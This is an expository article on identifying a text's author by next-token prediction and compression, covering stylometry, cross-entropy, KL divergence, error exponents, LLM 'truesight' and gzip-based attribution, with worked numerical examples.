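# Authorship attribution as a by-product of next-token prediction

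## What does it mean to identify an author by prediction?

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, list murders disguised as suicides, hijacked accounts and fake reviews among the cases that have called for it. Historians and literary scholars use it on essays and books whose authorship is in doubt. For most of its history, attribution has relied on measuring style. An analyst picks some features of writing, counts them in the doubtful text and in samples from each candidate, and sees whose counts match.

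Prediction is another way to identify an author. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its predictions for a passage improve when its training data included other writing by the same person, or when some of that writing comes directly before the passage. Anyone who can see the probabilities can therefore compare candidates and guess that the author is the one whose writing makes the passage most predictable. This method, called likelihood attribution, doesn't require training a separate classifier or deciding beforehand what counts as style.

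The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots also get most of their training from predicting text. If likelihood attribution works on them, they learned to tell authors apart without being trained specifically to do so. Whether a developer could remove that ability is a separate question.

### Attribution and verification

The difficulty of attribution depends a good deal on whether the list of candidates is certain to include the true author. Huang and colleagues call it a closed-class problem when it is. In an open-class problem, the author may be someone else, so the right answer may be "none of these". Comparing probabilities always puts one candidate first, even when nobody on the list wrote the text. Catching that error requires a further test of whether the top candidate's score is good enough in absolute terms. A method can be highly accurate on a closed list of eight novelists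 and still fail to catch this error on an open one.

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or a text and a set of writing samples from one candidate, have the same author. Because there are no other candidates to compare, a verifier needs either a threshold or a stand-in for "any other writer", such as a general model given no sample from the candidate. Verification and attribution are fairly easy to convert into each other. Running a verifier on every candidate gives an attribution, and verifying the top candidate from an attribution is one way to handle cases where the true author may not be on the list.

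### Counting chosen features

The older approach is stylometry, the quantitative analysis of writing style. A famous case is the Federalist Papers, 77 newspaper essays of 1787–88 that urged New York to ratify the US Constitution. Twelve of them were disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted function words (articles, prepositions and conjunctions), whose rates stay fairly stable whatever the topic. Hamilton used *upon* about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once per six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays.

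The skill lies in choosing what to count. In 1941 Mosteller and Frederick Williams tried sentence length on the undisputed papers, but the averages were too close to tell the two men apart, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The rate of a word like *war* varies a great deal, but with the essay's subject rather than its author, and Mosteller and Wallace regarded such words as dangerous. They narrowed several thousand words to a pool of 165.

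### From the next token to the whole text

Language models work on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a fixed list of words would always miss some, whereas any word can be split into known pieces, down to single letters if necessary. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Likelihood attribution uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the author actually wrote.

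The chain rule of probability turns them into a probability for the whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Jurafsky and Martin work an example with a very small model that predicts each word from only the one before it, built from questions people asked a restaurant guide for Berkeley. For "I want English food" the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68 (the last is for the sentence ending there), and the product is about 0.000031. The product is so small mainly because of the 0.0011, the probability of *English* after *want*. Questions from a different set of diners would have given a different probability for that pair. An LLM multiplies probabilities in the same way, but conditions on thousands of earlier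 tokens.

Products like this soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and log-loss is that sum with the sign reversed, so that lower is better:

$$\text{log-loss}=-(\log_2 p_1+\log_2 p_2+\dots+\log_2 p_n)$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first token, $p_2$ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on, as in the chain rule. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. Researchers usually divide the total by the number of tokens. Cross-entropy is a model's expected log-loss on text drawn from a given source, so it depends on both the model and the source. In experiments, researchers can only measure the average log-loss over a finite sample, which they commonly also call cross-entropy.

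Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log-loss per token in bits, or *e* to the power of the average in nats. It works as an effective number of choices per token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". On this text, a model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, while one that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, they report perplexities of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

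### Four tokens and two candidates

Suppose the disputed text is four tokens long and there are two candidates, A and B. Each has an author-specific model, that is, a language model trained or fine-tuned on that person's writing.

| Token | Probability, A's model | Bits | Probability, B's model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
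| 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Whole text | 0.0025 | 8.64 | 0.000625 | 10.64 |

A's model averages 2.16 bits per token (a perplexity of 4.47), and B's averages 2.66 bits (a perplexity of 6.32). Over the whole text, the totals differ by 2 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so the text is four times as probable under A's model as under B's, and the evidence favours A by 4 to 1.

All of that comes from the first and third tokens. The second was hard to predict, at 3.32 bits, but equally hard for both models, so it does not favor either candidate. An unusual word is evidence of authorship only if it is more unusual for one candidate than for the other.

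The four-to-one ratio measures the strength of the evidence, which must be combined with what one believed beforehand. Mosteller and Wallace used the standard rule, Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the initial odds by the likelihood ratio to give the final odds. If the initial odds are even, the probability that A is the author is 80%. In Mosteller and Wallace's illustration, a reader who starts at 999 to 1 for Hamilton and then sees a word count that favours Madison by about 10 to 1 should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why the bits in the table add up.

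Perplexity is a per-token average, so it doesn't show how much evidence a text provides. If a 4,000-token text has a perplexity of 4.47 under one candidate's distribution and 6.32 under another's, the difference of half a bit per token adds up to 2,000 bits in favor of the first. A shorter text could have the same two perplexities but provide less evidence. How much text an attribution needs depends on the KL divergence between the candidates, which is the average extra log-loss from predicting one writer with the other's distribution.

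This approach resembles Mosteller and Wallace's Federalist study, which also compared the probability of a text under two authors. They represented the text as a set of word counts, used a simple statistical distribution for each word, and multiplied the words' likelihood ratios together, which assumes that the counts are independent. A language model scores every token in order, and the chain rule allows its probabilities to be multiplied without that assumption because each one takes the earlier tokens into account. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, train one small model per author and propose attributing a contested work to the author whose model has the lowest loss on it. They contrast this with methods that depend on explicitly specified features, such as function-word frequencies.

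This gain comes with a loss of protection against the influence of subject matter. No list excludes words tied to a topic, so *war* counts along with *upon*, and a candidate may be chosen for having written about the same subjects. In *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model*, Ge, Sun and Smith (2016) used perplexity to match lecture transcripts to the instructors of 16 online courses and found more confusion between courses on similar subjects.

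Technical problems can also produce a wrong answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that two perplexities are comparable only if both models use the same vocabulary, because a model that cuts the text into more pieces averages over more of them. If the disputed text was in one candidate's training data, that candidate's model will give it an artificially high probability. A model built from raw counts will give probability zero to any sequence missing from its samples, and one zero makes the whole product zero, so a candidate could be ruled out just because their samples lack a phrase such as "ruby slippers". The usual remedy, called smoothing, moves a little probability from frequent sequences to unseen ones. A model with more training text may also predict every author's writing better, which is presumably why Stropkay and colleagues gave each author's model the same number of training tokens.

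### Why a predictor is also a compressor

The bits in the table are very nearly the length of the file you would get by compressing the text with each model. A token of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, which is one bit at 0.5, two at 0.25, and 3.32 at 0.1.

Arithmetic coding achieves this. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval by the probabilities for the second symbol and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. The width of this part, 0.27, is 0.45 times the 0.6 that the model gave to I after A. After the last symbol, the interval's width equals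 the probability of the whole string, by the chain rule, and any number inside the interval identifies the string. Specifying such a number takes about −log₂ of the width in binary digits, so a narrower interval takes more digits. The overhead is a bit or two for the entire text, however long. The decoder uses the same model to make the same divisions, and at each step it picks the symbol whose interval contains the number.

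So A's model would compress the four tokens to about 8.64 bits and B's to about 10.64, apart from rounding to whole bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the same sum for code length and reaches the same conclusion, that compression performance depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

The equivalence also holds in reverse. If a compressor stores a text in ℓ bits, we can treat 2 to the power −ℓ as the probability it gives to the text. Delétang and colleagues do this with gzip, a common file compressor that was not designed to model language. This reverse equivalence is why file compression can also attribute texts.

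"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports how much a good predictor can shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Gzip reduced the text to 48.1% of its size, while Llama 2, an LLM with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. The second figure leaves out the model itself. If Llama 2 is counted as part of the compressed file, the result is about fourteen times the size of the original data, which makes it useless for saving disk space. The model's size hardly matters for attribution, because attribution depends on the difference between code lengths under two candidates' models, and models of equal size add the same amount to both.

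### The thesis, in two parts

Developers train an LLM by lowering its log-loss, which is equivalent to shortening the code for its training text. Training therefore favors learning anything that helps predict the rest of a text, and knowing who is writing it should help. *Truesight*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes its title from a nickname for LLMs' inferences about authors. It argues that these inferences are a "side effect" of learning to predict, and that the shortest description of a text probably includes a description of its author.

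The post also calls the writer the strongest predictor of which tokens come next, which seems too strong. In the *Wall Street Journal* figures above, using a single preceding word reduced perplexity from 962 to 170 without any information about who wrote the article. The argument requires only that authorship add some predictive information beyond what the context provides. The post's author concedes that most of the evidence is anecdotal, consisting of tweets and striking stories.

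The thesis combines two claims. The first is that anyone with access to the probabilities of a model that predicts well can identify a text's author by comparing those probabilities across candidates. Experimenters can test this by counting correct attributions, and the model does not need to be able to name the author. The second is that developers cannot remove this ability without making the model predict worse, because information about authorship helps prediction.

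The claim about removal needs separate support, because how much removing attribution would worsen prediction depends on how much authorship helps. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes measuring this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that unpack a model's internal state into a long list of simpler features. SAEs would be used to fix the model on author X while it predicts text by author Y, and the test would measure how much the predictions worsen. The essay gives a figure of about 0.01 bits per character, but only as an illustration. Over a letter of 2,000 characters, that comes to 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one for the right author over the wrong one. Yet a loss of that size might well go unnoticed when averaged over everything the model predicts, so a developer might be able to remove even very accurate attribution with little increase in log-loss.

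## Why should the true author's model predict a text best?

Likelihood attribution depends on the right author's model giving a text the lowest log-loss. If every candidate's model were perfect, this would provably hold on average. With real models it isn't guaranteed, and the wrong author's model can have the lowest loss even on a very long text.

The ideal model of an author *a* is a probability distribution $P_a$ over texts, where $P_a(x)$ is the probability that *a* would write exactly the text *x*. Nobody could write out this distribution for a real person, but the chain rule factors it into next-token probabilities, so it is the same kind of object as a language model. A developer with unlimited samples of *a*'s writing and a perfect training method would get $P_a$. The author-specific model that someone has actually trained is denoted $Q_a$.

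### Entropy and divergence

Suppose *a* writes a text and some model $Q$ predicts it. The expected log-loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P_a(x)\log_2 Q(x)\;=\;-\sum_x P_a(x)\log_2 P_a(x)\;+\;\sum_x P_a(x)\log_2\frac{P_a(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the author's entropy, $H(P_a)$. Even a perfect model has this loss, because people's word choices are not fully predictable. The second sum is the KL divergence $D(P_a\|Q)$, also called relative entropy, which is the extra loss from using $Q$ instead of $P_a$. So cross-entropy equals entropy plus divergence, and only the divergence depends on the model.

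Puglisi, Benedetto and colleagues illustrate the extra loss with Morse code in *Data compression and learning in time sequences analysis*. An Italian message takes longer to send in a code designed for English than in one designed for Italian, and the difference measures the divergence between the languages.

For a smaller example, suppose two authors differ only in how often they write *big* instead of *large*. Author A chooses *big* 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. A's entropy is 0.72 bits per choice. B's model needs 1 bit to encode either word, so the divergence is 0.28 bits when it predicts A's writing. When A's model predicts B's writing, the divergence is 0.32 bits. KL divergence generally differs between the two directions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

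Gibbs' inequality is the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses only the inequality $\ln t\le t-1$, which holds for every positive $t$ and is an equality only at $t=1$. In nats, and summing over the texts that $P$ can produce:

$$-D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\;\le\;\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)=\sum_x Q(x)-1\;\le\;0$$

The divergence is zero only if $Q$ matches $P$ everywhere, so no model, however large, predicts *a*'s writing better on average than $P_a$ does. Another model may well do better on a particular text.

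### The likelihood ratio

With two candidates, *a* and *b*, the evidence in a text *x* is the likelihood ratio $P_a(x)/P_b(x)$. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other use of the text gives a better test. Suppose an investigator will tolerate wrongly attributing up to 1% of *b*'s texts to *a*. Within that limit, the investigator will correctly attribute the most of *a*'s texts by choosing *a* whenever the ratio is above some threshold.

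Attributing a text *x* to *a* adds $P_a(x)$ to the share of *a*'s writing that is correctly identified and $P_b(x)$ to the share of *b*'s writing that is wrongly attributed to *a*. With a fixed limit on the wrongly attributed share, the investigator identifies the most of *a*'s writing by starting with the texts that have the highest ratio $P_a(x)/P_b(x)$.

Counting function words, as stylometry does, is also a way to sort texts by author, so it couldn't beat the likelihood ratio if both authors' distributions were known exactly. Discarding information, such as word order, can never increase the divergence between the two distributions. *A Controlled-Corpus Experiment in Authorship Identification by Cross-Entropy* similarly expects that sequences of features will probably outperform unordered collections of them for fine distinctions. But the Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes the exact distributions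 are known, so a good list of function words might still beat a poor language model.

For a longer list of candidates, Bayes' rule gives each one a probability:

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_a P_a(x)}{\sum_b \pi_b P_b(x)}$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the probability, before looking at the text, that *a* is the author, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest resulting probability makes the fewest errors on average. If all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, this is the candidate whose model has the lowest log-loss on the text.

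### How many tokens does it take?

From here on, let $D$ be the divergence per token. When *a* is writing, each token adds $D$ bits on average to the evidence for *a* over a rival, so $n$ tokens add $nD$ bits. With $N$ equally likely candidates, the true author starts at odds of about 1 to $N$ against the rest of the list. Bringing those odds up to even takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which gives a rough length of

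$$n\approx\frac{\log_2 N}{D}$$

Suppose each rival's model predicts the text 0.05 bits per token worse than the true author's. This small gap means the rival's perplexity is about 3.5% higher. It is close to the illustrative 0.01 bits per character in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, since an English token averages four or five characters. Picking the author out of 1,000 candidates then takes 10 bits, or about 200 tokens, and picking from a million takes 20 bits, or about 400 tokens. Each doubling of the list adds only 20 tokens, so about 660 tokens would be enough for a list of everyone alive.

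Raising the true author's probability from 50% to 99%, for a more confident identification, takes another 6.6 bits, or about 130 tokens. The formula also assumes that every rival's writing differs from the true author's by the same amount. In a real list of candidates, most of the difficulty comes from the few who write most like the true author.

Very short texts can be enough to tell sources apart when the sources differ greatly. In *What Can We Do With Small Corpora?*, Juola reports accurate judgments of language, and even of authorship, from only a few thousand characters. In later work, Juola (1998) suggests that about 20 words are sometimes enough to measure a divergence meaningfully. That study compared languages, which differ from each other far more than two writers of English do.

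Some pairs of authors are also much harder to separate than others. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) compares function-word profiles of 21 authors from the 19th century and finds that accuracy rises with the relative entropy between profiles. Using profiles of 100,000 words, the method correctly classified all 400 texts by Henry James and Washington Irving, but only 91% of those by Grant Allen and Robert Louis Stevenson, although each text was 10,000 words long. A 9% error rate between two candidates at that length falls far short of identifying one of 1,000 candidates from 200 tokens, presumably in part because a function-word profile discards most of the text.

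### Chance variation

The formula assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady rate. In practice, some tokens favour the wrong candidate, and a particular text may contain more of them than usual. Puglisi and colleagues note that such fluctuations grow with the square root of the text's length. The expected evidence grows in proportion to the length, so it eventually exceeds the fluctuations, but attribution is unreliable for short texts.

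For two similar authors who differ by 0.05 bits per token on average, the evidence from one token has a standard deviation of about 0.38 bits. If the tokens contribute independently, the evidence from 200 tokens averages 10 bits, with a standard deviation of 5.4 bits. About one text in six of that length would therefore provide less than 5 bits, half the average.

Chernoff information, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, measures how quickly these accidents become rare. For tokens drawn independently from $P$ or $Q$, it is

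$$C=-\min_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\;\log_2\sum_y P(y)^{\lambda}\,Q(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible tokens. With two equally likely candidates, the error rate of the best possible test falls roughly as $2^{-nC}$. $C$ is an example of an error exponent, meaning the rate at which errors disappear as the text gets longer.

$C$ is always smaller than $D$ when the two authors differ, and for similar authors it is about a quarter of $D$. For *big* and *large*, $C$ is 0.076 bits, while the divergences are 0.28 and 0.32 bits. $C$ is smaller because a mistake happens whenever a text by *a* drifts past the midpoint between the two authors, which is much more likely than *a* producing a text that is typical of *b*. $D$ is the error exponent when an investigator accepts missing, say, 5% of *a*'s texts and cares only about reducing false attributions to *a*.

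At $D=0.05$, $C$ is about 0.0125 bits. Adding up the chances that each rival overtakes the true author gives a length that is certainly sufficient:

| Candidates | Tokens for even odds, at the average rate | Tokens for 99% probability, at the average rate | Tokens sufficient for an error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 330 | 1,330 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 530 | 2,130 |

The last column is an upper estimate, because it counts an error twice when two wrong candidates score better than the true author on the same text. Even so, allowing for chance makes the lengths several times greater. The main conclusion still holds that they grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

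### When the models are wrong

All of this assumed that the investigator has $P_a$ and $P_b$. In practice there are only the trained models $Q_a$ and $Q_b$. The average advantage of the true author's model, per token, is then the difference between two cross-entropies. The author's entropy appears in both and cancels, leaving

$$D(P_a\|Q_b)-D(P_a\|Q_a)$$

Gibbs' inequality shows that both terms are nonnegative, but not which is larger. $Q_a$ has to fit *a* better than $Q_b$ does, which isn't guaranteed.

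If author A writes *big* 80% of the time and *large* otherwise, A's model can easily predict A worse than B's model does. Suppose the sample of A's writing contains only three such choices, all of them *big*, which would happen about half the time. A model trained on it might give *big* a probability of 0.99. Its divergence from the real A is 0.62 bits per choice, mostly because it gives *large* a probability of only 0.01 when A writes it 20% of the time. B's model, which gives *big* a probability of 0.5, has a divergence of only 0.28 bits. B's model therefore predicts A better by 0.34 bits per choice, even though A's model has correctly learned that A prefers *big*.

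With accurate models, a longer text is stronger evidence for the true author, but if the true author's model has a negative advantage, a longer text is stronger evidence for the wrong person. A deficit of just 0.1 bits per token adds up to 20 bits over 200 tokens, or odds of a million to one in favour of someone who didn't write the text.

The models need not be close to perfect, because only the errors that differ between candidates affect the result. If $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ each lose a full bit per token because both are small and badly trained, the two losses cancel. This is a good reason to build every candidate's model in the same way, from the same starting point.

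Unequal amounts of writing are an obvious cause of such differences. Stamatatos (2007), who compared methods on news texts about a single topic, describes having little training text for some candidates as realistic. It is a standard statistical result that a model of the right form with $k$ adjustable parameters, fitted to $m$ independent tokens by maximum likelihood, has an expected divergence from the truth of about $k/2m$ nats. If the true author's model has 10,000 parameters and is fitted to 100,000 tokens, this error is about 0.07 bits per token. If a rival 0.05 bits away has a million tokens of writing, the error in the rival's model adds only 0.007 bits to that gap. The true author's advantage is then about −0.015 bits, so the rival's model is expected to predict the text better. Neural networks don't follow this formula closely, but they also tend to predict an author worse when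 they have seen less of that author's writing.

### Authors who change and evidence that repeats

Treating an author as a single distribution raises another difficulty, because much of the theory concerns stationary sources, whose statistics stay the same over time. *Relative entropy via non-sequential recursive pair substitution* (Benedetto, Caglioti and colleagues, 2010) defines entropy and divergence per symbol for sources that are stationary and also ergodic, which means that one long enough sample represents the whole source. *A measure of relative entropy between individual sequences* (Ziv and Merhav, 1993) shows how to estimate a divergence directly from two sequences, using a technique related to file compression. It proves that the estimate converges to the true value for stationary sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

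No writer is a source of this kind, because the same person writes letters, reports and jokes, and writes differently at sixty than at twenty. If the disputed text is a letter and the only sample from *a* is a novel, then $Q_a$ is a model of *a*'s novels, and a model trained on somebody else's letters may predict the letter better. The comparison would then fail however much the candidates' real distributions differed, because the sample represents the wrong part of the author's writing.

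Tokens are also not independent pieces of evidence. This would do no harm if the probabilities were right, because the chain rule is exact for dependent tokens. Suppose a disputed letter is about whaling, and only *b*'s sample mentions whaling. The first appearance of the word *whaling* favours *b* a little. By the tenth, the topic is obvious, and accurate models of both candidates would give the word a high probability. If $Q_a$ adapts too slowly, it will keep giving *whaling* a low probability, and the comparison will count the letter's topic as evidence for *b* ten times.

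The resulting probabilities are far too confident. Counting each real piece of evidence ten times turns 2 bits into 20, and odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1. The ranking of the candidates may still be correct, but an investigator has to test the method on texts whose authors are known to find out how often a candidate with a 20-bit lead is the right person. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* attributes texts by lowest cross-entropy and also estimates a standard deviation for each candidate's value, which helps show when the top candidate is only marginally ahead.

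### A guarantee for dependent tokens

The usual proofs that averages converge with more data assume independent observations, so they don't cover text, where each word depends on the ones before it. To determine which language model generated a text, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) proved a version that does, in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*.

They consider the log-perplexity of a text under a model A, which is the average log-loss per token in nats. Some source B generates the text. At each position, B's probabilities and A's probabilities together determine an expected loss for the next token, given everything written so far. Averaging these expected losses along the text gives the average cross-entropy. The theorem bounds the chance that the log-perplexity, $\ell$, differs from the average cross-entropy, $h$, by $t$ or more over $n$ tokens. For small $t$ the bound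 is

$$\Pr\big(|\ell-h|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2c^2L^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant of about 8.2. If A and B are the same model, $L$ is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If they differ, $L$ is the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest non-zero probability that either model gives to a token.

The proof subtracts the expected loss at each position from the token's actual loss. The difference has an average of zero given the earlier tokens, although its size may depend on them. Such differences are called martingale differences, and their sums stay small in much the same way as sums of independent errors. The theorem also doesn't require a stationary source, because $h$ varies with the particular text as it proceeds.

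Radvand and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee for attribution by lowest log-perplexity. If the candidate models stay at least a minimum KL divergence apart along the text, the error rates fall exponentially with the text's length. With more candidates, the same guarantee requires extra text in proportion to the logarithm of their number, as in the $\log_2(N)/D$ formula. They also show that for some pairs of models, no test can make both kinds of error fall faster than exponentially.

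The guaranteed lengths are very conservative for similar candidates. In a variant that limits how much a single improbable token can count, Radvand and colleagues calculate that 440 tokens are enough to keep errors in telling two models apart to 1%, if the gap is one nat per token. They describe gaps of about that size as common between human and machine text. The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap, so at 0.05 bits (0.035 nats) it is about 366,000 tokens. The calculation from Chernoff information gives about 450 for the same gap. Most of the difference arises because the guarantee allows for the two models to assign very different probabilities to any token, whereas two similar authors give most tokens nearly the same probability.

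Actual performance was much better than the worst case. Radvand and colleagues tested four LLMs with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 300-token continuations of the openings of news stories and Wikipedia paragraphs. The test wrongly attributed text to a given model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia ones. The test had to distinguish Llama 3 from its close relative Llama 2, and Radvand and colleagues identify similarity within a model family as the main source of difficulty.

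Radvand and colleagues also describe a verification test that needs no list of rival sources. It accepts a text as A's if the text's log-perplexity under A is close to the average entropy of A's predictions along the text. Halving the permitted difference requires about four times as much text to keep the test from rejecting more of A's own texts. Another source's cross-entropy under A is its own entropy plus its divergence from A, so the test can wrongly accept that source's text if its entropy is lower than A's by about the size of the divergence. They therefore have to assume that the other source's cross-entropy is noticeably different from A's entropy.

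The attribution guarantee applies to text generated by models whose probabilities the investigator can calculate. When the candidates are two LLMs, $Q_a$ and $P_a$ are identical, so the model errors described above don't arise. The theorem behind the guarantee is more general, and its source B could be a person. But nobody has $P_a$ or $P_b$ for two human authors, so the investigator has to use fitted models. The theorem then shows that the log-perplexity of a long text under each fitted model settles close to the average cross-entropy under that model, but not that the true author's model will have the lower cross-entropy.

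## How does file compression identify an author?

An investigator who wants to compare candidates needs a fitted model of each one, and an ordinary file compressor can supply it. To shorten a file, the compressor has to exploit whatever repeats in it, and each writer tends to repeat different things. Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto (2002), in *Language Trees and Zipping*, attributed texts with gzip as follows:

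1. Compress a known text by one candidate and note the size.
2. Append a piece of the disputed text to the end of the known text, compress the combined file and note its size.
3. Subtract the first size from the second, which gives the extra bytes that the disputed text costs after that known text.
4. Do the same for every known text, and choose the author of the one that gives the fewest extra bytes.

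They tried this on 90 texts by 11 Italian authors, treating each text in turn as the disputed one and comparing it separately with each of the other 89. In 84 cases (93.3%), the text with the fewest extra bytes was by the same author. In 89 cases, at least one of the two texts with the fewest extra bytes was by the same author. A text picked at random would be by the right author about 10% of the time.

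The authors range from Dante to Pirandello, covering about seven centuries of Italian. Some of the success must come from changes in the language, which would not help to separate two people writing in the same decade.

### Pointers to earlier text

Gzip uses LZ77, an algorithm Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. LZ77 reads a file from start to finish. When the next few characters have occurred before, it replaces them with a pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier occurrence and the length of the match. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* illustrates this with the string `qwhhABCDhhABCDzABCDhhz`, which becomes `qwhhABCDhh(6,4)z(11,6)z`. The first pointer means "go back 6 characters and copy 4", which gives ABCD.

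In *Moby-Dick*, the strings that LZ77 replaces most often include "in the", "from the" and a full stop followed by "The". These are mostly the function words that stylometry counts, although LZ77 was not designed to look for them. The longest string it replaces is an 80-character piece of a comic refrain. A compressor therefore uses both grammatical habits and repeated passages.

The size of a pointer depends on the probability of the string it replaces. A string with probability *p* occurs about once every 1/*p* characters, so its last occurrence is about 1/*p* characters back. Recording that distance takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the code length that an explicit probability model would give. In Puglisi and colleagues' example, "the" occurs roughly every ten characters in English, so its pointer takes about 3.3 bits for the distance and 1.6 for the length, compared with 24 bits for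 the three letters uncompressed.

Now suppose the compressor has read a sample of *N* characters and reaches the disputed text. Let *c* be the cross-entropy of the disputed text under the sample's author, in bits per character. A string of *n* characters from the disputed text has a probability of about $2^{-cn}$ of starting at any given place in the sample. With *N* places to look, the longest match will have a length of about

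$$n\approx\frac{\log_2 N}{c}$$

A pointer to one of *N* places takes $\log_2 N$ bits and replaces *n* characters. Dividing the bits by the characters gives *c* bits per character, so the extra bytes estimate the cross-entropy. This calculation leaves out the bits that encode each match's length, which matter less as the sample grows.

A pointer to a position in a sample of 32,768 characters takes 15 bits. If the true author's cross-entropy is 2 bits per character, the matches average 7.5 characters, compared with 7.1 for a rival at 2.1 bits. The difference of 0.1 bits per character adds up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, over a disputed text of 10,000 characters.

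Gzip is a poor model of English in absolute terms. It needs about 2 bits per character, while Claude Shannon's experiments with human guessers put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3. Most of this inefficiency cancels out when comparing candidate authors, because it adds a similar number of bits for each one.

Benedetto and colleagues also wanted an estimate of the KL divergence. For this they subtract what the disputed text costs after another text by its own author:

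$$S_{AB}=\frac{(L_{A+b}-L_A)-(L_{B+b}-L_B)}{|b|}$$

Here $L$ is a compressed size in bits, *b* is a short text by author B, *A* and *B* are longer texts by the two authors, and $|b|$ is the number of characters in *b*. Attribution doesn't need the second bracket, which is the same for every candidate and can't be computed without knowing who wrote *b*.

### Window size and adaptation

Gzip can refer back only 32,768 characters, a limit that keeps the search fast. If the sample is a 500,000-character novel, gzip can use only the last 7% of it. The usable part also shrinks as gzip moves through the disputed text. By the end of a 15,000-character text, fewer than 18,000 characters of the sample are still within reach. More known writing ought to improve the model of a candidate, but gzip can't use more than a fairly small amount.

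The other practical problem is that the compressor doesn't stop learning when the sample ends. At first it finds its matches in the sample, but as it reads more of the disputed text it increasingly finds them there instead. It then measures how well the disputed text predicts itself, which reveals nothing about the candidates. Puglisi and colleagues worked out where the change happens. For a sample of *N* characters, the crossover comes at a length of about

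$$N^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{h}{h+d}$$

where *h* is the entropy of the disputed text and *d* is its divergence from the sample, both per character. Take *h* as 2 bits and *N* as 32,768. For a candidate at a divergence of 0.05 bits, the crossover comes after about 25,000 characters. At 0.5 bits, it comes after about 4,100. Adaptation therefore helps the worst-fitting candidates first, which narrows the gap between them and the right one.

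Benedetto and colleagues appended pieces of 1 to 15 kilobytes to samples of 32 to 64 kilobytes, and found that the size of the piece made little difference to the results. The formula suggests the same for similar authors. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* describes a stricter version in which the program looks for matches only in the sample, not in the disputed text. This version's success rate on 87 Italian texts was again about 93%, so adaptation to the disputed text probably had little effect on accuracy in the original experiment.

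### Cross-parsing

Ziv and Merhav's 1993 estimate of divergence cuts the disputed text into phrases, each the longest string that occurs anywhere in the sample. It does not adapt to the disputed text, and it has no window.

Suppose the disputed text is "the mat on the cat" and one candidate's sample is "the cat sat on the mat". The longest string that begins the disputed text and also occurs in the sample is "the mat". The next is "on the", with the spaces around it, and the last is "cat", so three phrases cover the text. If another candidate's sample is "a dog lay by the door", the procedure finds "the" twice and has to take almost everything else one letter at a time, for a total of eleven phrases. When the samples are the same length, the best match is the candidate whose sample covers the text in the fewest phrases.

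Puglisi and colleagues give the full estimate for two sequences of *n* characters, a disputed text *z* and a sample *x*:

$$\Delta(z\|x)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[c(z|x)\log_2 n-c(z)\log_2 c(z)\Big]$$

The comparison produces $c(z|x)$ phrases. Each needs a pointer of about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the first term is the cross-entropy. The second term estimates the entropy of *z* by dividing it into $c(z)$ phrases using only its own earlier text. The divergence estimate approaches the true value much faster than zipping does as the texts get longer.

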